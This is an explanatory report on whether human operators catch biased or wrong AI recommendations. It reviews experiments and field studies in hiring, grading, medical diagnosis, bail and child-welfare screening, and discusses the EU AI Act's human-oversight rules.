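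Participants' attitudes toward AI were the strongest predictor of performance in *Bias in the Loop*. The researchers surveyed these attitudes a week before the task, and sceptical participants detected more errors and were more accurate. That advantage depends on the AI making enough mistakes to find. With a system that is nearly always right, a sceptic who overrides it often will do worse than someone who accepts everything.

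## Whether operators catch biased recommendations, and what helps

An operator who can't reliably tell good advice from bad is a weak safeguard against a biased model, yet employers and lawmakers often rely on human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without it. The paper also notes that systems with a person in the process often receive less scrutiny than those that decide alone.

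### What the law expects of the operator

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Those requirements cover matters such as training data quality, so the operator has to catch the problems they don't prevent.

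Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be free to disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and be able to stop the system. The article requires oversight to be effective but does not specify how many wrong recommendations an effective operator should catch.

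These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

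Even an operator who knows about automation bias may be unable to see that a model treats two groups differently. A recruiter who finds that the model wrongly rejected a woman can't tell from that case whether it wrongly rejects men as often. Suppose the model recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. Among 20 applicants of each sex, it would recommend ten men and eight women on average, and a difference of two could easily be due to chance. A researcher would normally want nearly 400 applicants of each sex to detect a gap of this size.

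### Hiring with a racially biased AI

Wilson and colleagues tested what people do with racially biased recommendations. They analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and then chose three candidates to interview.

Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white men, and the other two were both black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. The fifth lacked the right qualifications and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Names and memberships, such as in an Asian student union, indicated the candidates' race. The researchers used ChatGPT-4o to write the work histories, then had 40 other people rate them and picked four of similar quality for each job. Half of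 the 16 jobs were well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves, under six conditions:

- no recommendations
- neutral recommendations, with one white and one non-white candidate recommended
- a moderate preference for white candidates
- a moderate preference for non-white candidates
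- a severe preference for white candidates, with both of them recommended and neither of the others
- a severe preference for non-white candidates, with both of them recommended and neither of the others

To set the moderate rates, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés by how closely they matched the job descriptions. These models favoured white candidates for both well-paid and poorly paid jobs. For the moderate preference for non-white candidates, the researchers used the same rates with the groups reversed.

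Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the percentage of cases in which white candidates were the majority, first in the AI's recommendations and then in the participants' choices.

| AI's preference | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Poorly paid jobs: AI | Poorly paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
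| No recommendations | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when the AI gave neutral recommendations or none at all. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They resisted severe bias a little, but for well-paid jobs the share of white-majority shortlists still differed by 81 percentage points depending on the direction of that bias.

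The 90% figure counts shortlists, not people, and a shortlist with a white majority still included one non-white candidate. At 90%, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each non-white candidate about 55%, a ratio of 58%, which is far below the four-fifths threshold. The moderately biased AI led to selection rates of about 88% for white candidates and 63% for non-white candidates, a ratio of 71%, which would also fall short. Without AI, both rates were about 75%.

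These participants passed on the AI's bias without adding to it, whichever group it favoured. An AI that favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs would therefore have reduced or reversed the existing inequality in those jobs.

Thinking poorly of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, the share of white-majority shortlists for well-paid jobs was still about 45 percentage points lower when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when there was no AI. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. This part of the analysis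 was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI after making their choices.

### How far the hiring result applies

The candidates' equal qualifications make it clear that the recommendations caused the racial gap, but they also meant that participants lost almost nothing by following the AI. A participant who must leave out one of four similar candidates needs some way to break the tie, and the AI's opinion is a reasonable one. The experiment does not show that people would accept a clearly weaker candidate because the AI preferred him.

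Participants also had little chance to notice a pattern, because each completed four scenarios and only one had severe bias. A recruiter who uses the same tool for months would see many more recommendations but could still miss a moderate gap, judging by the earlier calculation. The scenario without AI always came first, so practice might explain some of the difference between it and the others. This doesn't affect the comparison between biased and neutral recommendations, because those scenarios appeared in random order.

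The researchers discarded a third of the original 2,300 scenarios. In 345, the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, and another 429 contained mistakes in how often the AI recommended each group. The remaining participants were therefore more attentive than the full sample, but they were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices.

The mammogram study from the previous section gives little reason to count on professional experience to catch bad recommendations. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Unlike the hiring experiment, this task had right answers, and the radiologists usually gave them when the suggestion was correct.

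The simulated AI's moderate bias towards white candidates may not match current products, since several newer chat models lean slightly towards black candidates. This matters less for conclusions about operators, because participants followed the bias whichever group it favoured.

### Harsh and lenient mistakes

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece had an easier task. Each reviewed one piece of student work in their own subject, with a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, so the correct grade was easy to work out. Someone had supposedly already graded the work 5 out of 10, and the teachers decided what grade it deserved.

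The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a human colleague or an AI system, and randomly showed the teachers work with either four right answers or one. The 5 was too harsh for the work with four right answers, where the correct grade was 8, and too lenient for the work with one, where it was 2. The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the correct grade, on average.

| Grade already given | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
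|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger if teachers believed the grade came from an AI, after adjusting for the teachers' age, education, experience and other characteristics. Without this adjustment, the average error was 14% larger.

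For lenient grades, the label made no clear difference, but the confidence interval is wide and includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. In a combined analysis, though, the label mattered significantly more when the grade was harsh.

Teachers left much of every kind of mistake in place, whether the AI or a human colleague had made it. When the AI's grade was 3 points too lenient, an average error of 1.81 points remained after review, compared with 1.58 when it was 3 points too harsh. Labeling a grade as the AI's increased the remaining error only when the grade was too harsh.

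Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. They asked the teachers to rate the ability, fairness and other qualities of the AI or colleague that graded first, and estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing their grades, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that teachers' distrust of the AI "didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

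The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. Differences between these groups and other teachers are less certain, because some confidence intervals overlap. Still, the result gives employers no reason to assume that staff who are comfortable with technology will be better at checking it. The 2026 EU amendment also weakened the Act's training requirement, so organisations need only take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

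The teachers were not told the student's race or sex, so the experiment does not show whether they would correct mistakes more readily for one group than another. If an AI grader consistently marked one group's work 3 points too low, and teachers responded as they did here, their review would remove roughly half of that bias.

### Better judgment or less trust

Remedies for automation bias can help operators tell good advice from bad, or make them more reluctant to follow any advice. Both effects reduce the number of wrong recommendations that operators accept, so researchers who count only those can't tell which effect a remedy had.

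Suppose an operator initially disagrees with an AI in 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. Before any remedy, the operator follows 80% of the correct advice and 60% of the incorrect advice.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 80% | 60% | 72 |
| Less trust in all advice | 60% | 40% | 60 |
| Better judgment of advice | 80% | 40% | 76 |

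Both remedies cut the share of bad advice that the operator followed from 60% to 40%, but the one that reduced trust also made the operator's decisions worse overall. Reducing trust would help if the AI were usually wrong when the AI and the operator disagreed, but an organisation with such an AI would do better to stop using it. Encouraging general suspicion would also be wrong for the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues, who already gave AI predictions too little weight.

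Reduced trust in a biased model has another drawback. If operators override the model more often but at random, they will narrow the gap between groups but also discard good recommendations about both. They will narrow the gap without this loss if they can tell which recommendations are wrong.

### Taking an implicit association test first

An implicit association test, or IAT, measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures into paired categories. In the version Wilson and colleagues used, people are said to associate "white" with "high status" if they sort faster when those two categories share a key than when "white" shares a key with "low status". The test takes about five minutes, and many employers already use it in unconscious bias training.

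Half the participants in the hiring experiment took the IAT before they chose candidates and half took it afterwards. Those who took it first were less likely to follow common stereotypes in their choices. They were about 13% more likely to favour black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. When the choice was between white and Asian candidates, the difference came from poorly paid jobs, for which they were about 13% less likely to favour Asian candidates.

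The evidence for this is modest. The effect of task order differed significantly between well-paid and poorly paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant after correction. Participants' IAT scores did not predict their choices, so if taking the test helped, it may have done so only by reminding people about stereotypes, and a short note might have worked as well.

The researchers did not show that the IAT helped people judge the AI's advice. They averaged the reported shift over scenarios with biased, neutral and no recommendations. A general shift towards non-white candidates for well-paid jobs would offset an AI's bias towards white candidates but reinforce a bias towards non-white candidates. The IAT therefore seems to have changed participants' preferences between groups, and there is no sign that it changed their trust in the AI or their ability to spot its mistakes.

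### Explaining the recommendation

Many developers add explanations to their systems, such as a chart of which facts most influenced a prediction. In theory, an operator who knows why the AI made a recommendation can notice when the reason is bad. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant for "no management experience" but her CV lists ten years of it, the recruiter can quickly catch the mistake.

Experiments have often failed to find that benefit from explanations. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The explanations seem to have increased trust in good and bad advice alike, whereas an operator with a biased model needs to tell the two apart. Zhang and colleagues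 studied people who predicted others' incomes, and found that explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make decisions less accurate. Telling people how confident the AI was did affect their trust.

In other studies cited by Wilson and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance. They also cite evidence that the benefit depends on the type of explanation and is greater for difficult tasks. One plausible reason is that an explanation helps only when checking it is easier than solving the problem without it.

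Bias against a group is harder to expose this way than an ordinary mistake. As the résumé tests showed, a model's written reasoning may not mention an applicant's race or sex even when changing either one changes the decision. A recruiter who read such explanations would find job-related reasons for every decision and might trust the model more.

### Showing how biased the model is

Daish and colleagues took a more direct approach by designing a chart that shows how strongly a model favours white or black people overall and how much each fact, such as the number of previous offences, contributes to that bias. They tested it on 48 people from the United States, half of them black and half white, with no special expertise in parole. Participants read profiles of real and synthetic offenders and decided whether to release them. The researchers had constructed the profiles so that race and sex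 were unrelated to reoffending.

Every participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and the bias chart. The order of the three conditions varied. The researchers calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between black and white offenders, regardless of which group was judged more accurately. The average difference was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with recommendations alone, and 11 when the chart was added. The pattern was similar for men and women. The paper's title states that fairness explanations improve fairness.

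Participants made different numbers of decisions, which casts doubt on that conclusion. Someone who makes eight decisions judges four black and four white offenders, so one extra mistake about either group changes the gap by 25 percentage points. If everyone were right 60% of the time for both groups, close to the accuracy participants achieved, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points after 8 decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32.

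| | Decisions per person | Gap reported between races | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendations and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have come from asking more questions. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran before the study showed no significant effect from the differing numbers of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. Giving each participant the same number of decisions in every condition would settle the matter.

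The experiment also could not show whether the chart helps people recognise bad advice. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, so they contained no useful information. The charts were generated from random numbers, and "high-bias" and "low-bias" charts appeared equally often with each recommendation, so a participant who trusted the AI only when the chart showed little bias would have gained nothing. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions.

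Participants' decisions to refuse parole seemed to become more accurate. On average, 45% of the people they refused without AI went on to reoffend, compared with 63% when they had the chart. But half the offenders in the study reoffended, so 45% is worse than chance and does not fit well with 60% accuracy. This may be because the researchers counted participants who refused nobody as zero, which would happen most often when people made only eight decisions.

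A better test would use a model with a known bias and a chart that accurately described that bias. There is some evidence that people rely on an AI less once they notice that it is biased. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with 260 people that found this effect with an AI that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. But relying on a model less doesn't necessarily improve judgment. If a model underrates women, the recruiter should become more sceptical of its low scores for women, not of everything it recommends.

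### Deciding before seeing the advice

A popular proposal is to make operators record their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think about it. Operators have to look at the evidence first, and should then treat the recommendation as a second opinion.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea on 48 people whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

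The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then lowered its accuracy with each block of ten recordings, from 90% in the first to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the last. In the last block they also played each heart sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Those who decided before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first, and in the last block they did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65%. The AI was always wrong in that block, so the decide-first group agreed with a wrong answer 48% of the time. Anyone who noticed this could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of every recommendation.

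Participants in the decide-first group had not become worse at the task. The accuracy of their initial answers did not change significantly from block to block, and in the last three blocks these answers were more accurate than their final ones. They were giving up correct answers they had just recorded. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell as the experiment went on. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when the doctors kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent AI, they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned on their own that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

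Deciding first therefore did not help participants tell good advice from bad. It did not make them more sceptical either, since the two groups' trust in the AI did not differ significantly. Participants were less accurate than the AI in the first block, so they must also have rejected some good advice.

The study was small, and few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero in 40 cases. Because of the mismatched pictures, we also can't tell how much of the result in the last block was due to the wrong advice. But the finding is consistent with the Anthropic trial, in which analysts often gave up positions they had already taken. Seeing the AI's suggestion first is not always harmful, as the Jobindex recruiters' shortlists showed.

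Asking for an initial answer gives an employer or hospital the record it needs to count wrong switches. Schlicker and colleagues think the practice may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time.

### Checks by the organisation

The hospital or developer can detect some problems that a doctor can't. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that they monitor a system's results across many patients for changes in how often it reports a disease, both overall and in particular groups. An employer with thousands of applicants could compare recommendations for men and women, and would have far more than the 400 of each needed to detect a 10-point gap.

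To do this, an organisation needs to know which group each person belongs to, but data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnic origin and health. The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems.

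Through monitoring, an organisation can learn that a model needs correcting or should no longer be in use, which no operator in these experiments could have discovered. Monitoring doesn't help an operator decide whether to accept a particular recommendation. An organisation can also change how people make the decision. One of the few rules in Article 14 that change the procedure itself requires two people to verify a match separately, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Separate checks matter because adding a co-pilot in the flight simulator did not reduce errors.

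## How operators' own prejudice shapes which advice they follow

An organisation can correct every gap in its model's recommendations and still make unequal decisions, because operators choose which recommendations to follow. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes. For example, a judge might accept a warning about a black defendant but dismiss the same warning about a white one. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment passed on the AI's bias without adding to it. However, some studies of courts and welfare agencies have found that operators widened a gap, while others have found that they narrowed one.

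### Unequal decisions from equal recommendations

Suppose a model assesses 100 defendants from each of two groups and recommends releasing 60 and detaining 40 in each group. The judge is more likely to accept lenient advice when it concerns Group A and harsh advice when it concerns Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends release | 60 | 60 |
| Judge detains them anyway | 6 | 18 |
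| Model recommends detention | 40 | 40 |
| Judge releases them anyway | 16 | 4 |
| Total overrides | 22 | 22 |
| Total released | 70 | 46 |

The model's selection-rate gap between the two groups is zero, but the judge's is 24 percentage points. An auditor who only compared override rates would miss this, because the judge overrode the model for 22% of each group. When overriding the model, the judge mostly released people in Group A and detained people in Group B, so the auditor has to count harsh and lenient overrides separately.

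Scores usually differ between groups, and judges may override borderline scores more often than extreme ones. The basic measure of selective adherence therefore compares how often judges override scores in each direction for people from different groups who have the same score.

A difference in this rate does not prove prejudice, because operators may know legitimate facts that the score leaves out. Suppose a judge can learn from the police report whether a defendant threatened the victim, but the model has no access to it. If 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B defendants recommended for release had made threats, a judge who detained exactly those people would override release recommendations twice as often for Group B without considering anyone's group. Equal override rates can also mislead. If threats were more common in Group A, equal rates could mean that the judge was harsher on Group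 B.

*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reports that racial gaps in re-arrest persist among people with the same score on COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending at the centre of the ProPublica dispute. A judge who treats people with the same score differently by race might be responding to that gap. But the gap may partly reflect policing, so it would not necessarily justify the judge's decision.

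Researchers can reduce these problems with an experiment that controls what operators know. In real courts, they can check whether overrides turned out to be right, or compare judges who receive similar cases more or less at random. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the second approach to attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions.

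### Risk scores in the hands of lay people

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online in the United States to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Green and Chen chose 500 real defendants whom courts had released, so they knew what each had done after release. Each participant read descriptions of 25 defendants and estimated the risk in steps of ten percentage points, with a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw the prediction of a risk tool that Green and Chen had built to resemble those in American courts, and the other 250 did not.

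The tool used the defendant's age, type of offence, and past arrests, convictions and failures to appear in court. Participants saw the same facts plus the defendant's race and gender. They had no police report or courtroom impression, so private information cannot explain why they treated the tool's advice differently for different defendants.

Green and Chen used a group version of the weight of advice to measure how much the tool influenced predictions about each defendant. They treated the average prediction made without the tool as the first estimate and the average made with it as the final one.

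When the tool's prediction was below the unaided average, its influence was almost the same for black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When the prediction was above that average, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Participants therefore accepted unfavourable advice more readily when the defendant was black.

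The difference is smaller than those figures suggest. Where the tool predicted a higher risk than the unaided average, the gap was only about 11 percentage points, and dividing by such a small number magnifies slight shifts. The tool raised predictions of risk by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.076). When Green and Chen treated each prediction separately instead of averaging by defendant, the increases were 7.7 and 6.4 points, and the difference was significant (p = 0.003).

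They also counted how often participants departed from the tool's prediction, and in which direction.

| Participant's prediction | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the tool's | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same as the tool's | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower than the tool's | 29.2% | 37.2% |

As in the example of the judge, participants agreed with the tool equally often for both groups, but the direction of their departures differed. Race had no significant effect on these departures once Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' other characteristics. Participants tended to go above the tool's prediction for people who were younger, faced a violent charge or had longer records, and the black defendants had more prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates on average. The tool had already used those facts, so participants were counting them twice, as the radiologists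 in an earlier section did with the same shadow. This mistake disadvantages the group with longer records even if the person making it has no racial prejudice.

Race remained significant in the analysis of influence, alongside violent charges and prior convictions. The experiment is therefore evidence of both double counting and a direct response to race, but the direct response appeared in only one of the two measures.

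The paper's abstract overstates the findings when it says that using the tool led to higher risk predictions about black defendants and lower ones about white defendants. When the tool predicted lower risk than unaided participants did, using it lowered predictions by 14 points for both races. It also improved accuracy by a similar proportion for both groups, closing about 59% of the gap between unaided participants' performance and the tool's own. However, participants could not judge how fair the tool was, because their fairness ratings had no significant relationship with the difference between its false positive rates for black and white defendants.

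Predicting a risk is different from deciding what to do about it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested whether seeing a risk score changes how much weight people give to risk compared with other goals. Their 2,140 lay participants made simulated decisions about bail and government loans. In the bail task, seeing the score made participants more sensitive to perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. This increase need not come from a stereotype, because giving more weight to risk for everyone has a greater effect on a group with higher scores.

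### Stereotypes among Dutch civil servants and other professionals

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested selective adherence more directly in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. The researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

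Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, with 605 participants, compared advice from an algorithm with advice from an expert and did not test for stereotypes. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiment showed no automation bias in this sense.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would therefore not have removed the bias, which was in how people received the advice.

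The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both its timing and its type of participant. Civil servants may have behaved differently even without the scandal, or may have been careful because they recognised what the researchers were testing. The stereotype effect appeared in one of the two experiments that tested for it.

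*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI's advice, so human oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination.

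The fair AI reduced gender bias in participants' decisions, but their own biases still affected their choices. Improving the model helped because people followed its advice, but they did not always follow it, which limited the benefit. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

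In March 2011 Kentucky began using a new version of its checklist for assessing defendants before trial. Officials answered twelve questions and added up the points, for example seven if the defendant had a pending case and two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Judges learned the defendant's risk level but not the exact score (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

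That June, the state began to recommend that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money bail. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. How the scores were calculated did not change, so researchers could study what happened when the same prediction came with explicit advice.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared 142,089 cases before and after the change, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Before the change, 31% of white defendants and 30% of black defendants received lenient bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. These estimates are adjusted for the exact score, the charge, the judge, the county and other factors. The difference of about 8 points was statistically significant.

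Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4, compared with 5.3 for white defendants), so there would have been some racial gap in lenient bail even if judges had followed every recommendation. Albright estimates that this gap would have been 3.3 percentage points, but the actual gap was 9.3.

The before-and-after comparison also partly answers the objection about private information. If black defendants had more unfavourable facts in their files than white defendants with the same scores, judges could have acted on those facts before June 2011. A gap that appears only after the recommendations arrive is more likely to come from how judges responded to them.

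Most of the racial difference in the reform's effect came from judges in some counties following the recommendations more than judges in others, so we can't conclude from it that individual judges were treating black and white defendants differently. In over half of Kentucky's counties fewer than 5% of defendants were black, while in a handful more than 30% were. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the reform, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

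Suppose a rural judge follows 60% of lenient recommendations and a city judge follows 40%, and each treats both races identically. Among defendants with lenient recommendations, the rural judge sees 190 white and 10 black defendants, and the city judge sees 100 of each. Across the two courts, 53% of these white defendants receive lenient bail but only 42% of the black defendants do. An auditor who pooled the cases would find an 11-point racial gap that disappears when each judge is examined separately.

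This helps explain why accounts of the Kentucky reform seem to disagree. The Intercept (2020) reported a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black. Green and Chen cite an earlier analysis by Megan Stevenson as finding no effect on racial disparities. According to Albright, Stevenson found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient, and that the change in disparities disappeared once she allowed for differences between courts. Whether the reform increased inequality therefore depends on whether one compares defendants across the state or within the same court.

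The cause of the difference between judges is still uncertain. For every 10-point increase in the share of black defendants a judge saw, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker. Prejudice against black defendants could explain this if it makes judges less lenient towards everyone in counties where many defendants are black. Albright suggests instead that judges in racially mixed counties may expect the recommendation to give them less political protection if a released defendant commits a crime. The link between the share of black defendants and judges' responses also lost statistical significance when she accounted for whether a county was rural, so some other difference between rural and urban counties may be responsible.

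In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates the recommendations' effect more cautiously, because the reform also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions near the high-risk cut-off to the recommendations. The racial figures come from the 2024 version.

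### What judges add when they override

Kentucky's judges used their discretion often. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, calculated that following every recommendation would have raised the pre-trial release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge rejected the default of release without money bail about two-thirds of the time. In Virginia, judges receive risk assessments when they sentence people for certain nonviolent felonies. The median judge there diverted from prison only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

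In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentencing with and without the Virginia tool. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. Albright cites their work as showing, like her own, that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same score.

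The clearest pattern in Virginia involved age. The tool gave young people higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges were systematically lenient towards them. An auditor would therefore find a large gap in override rates by age. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this leniency to the long-standing view that young people are less to blame for their crimes. The judges did not necessarily misjudge the risk, because they were also considering culpability, which the tool was not built to measure. Override rates can therefore differ between groups because judges have aims other than predicting risk, as well as because they have different information. It would be much harder to defend a racial gap this way, since courts have no accepted principle that one race is less culpable than another.

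If judges override an algorithm because they know something useful, their overrides should turn out better than random ones. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 people, 30 of whom would miss court or be arrested again if released, and a judge releases 20 of them. If the judge chose those 20 at random, six of them, on average, would miss court or be arrested again. If the judge has useful information that the algorithm lacks, the number should be lower than six.

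In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed ways to compare judges with an algorithm on real bail decisions, despite selective labels. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

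This weakens the claim that overrides usually reflect a judge's superior knowledge, but it does not show that the other judges were prejudiced, because random overrides make decisions less accurate without necessarily favouring either race. A general rule about discretion is also hard to defend, since removing discretion would have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse.

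### Child-welfare screeners who narrowed the gap

The strongest evidence in favour of operators comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a screener decides whether to "screen in" the report (send it for investigation). Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score from 1 to 20 that predicts the child's risk from administrative records. For the highest scores, investigation is the default and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

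A technical fault created a natural test of the screeners' judgment. For some time the system miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so some displayed scores were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, which the operators in the previous section mostly failed to do.

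That result concerns accuracy and does not show whether screeners treated black and white children equally. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined this in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, using four years of decisions and interviews with screeners. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of children screened in would have been 20 percentage points higher for black children than for white children. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. They said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

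The county later supplied an updated dataset and different instructions for preparing it. When the same team reran its calculations in 2022, some minor results changed, but not the main finding that the tool alone would have produced a larger racial disparity than the screeners did.

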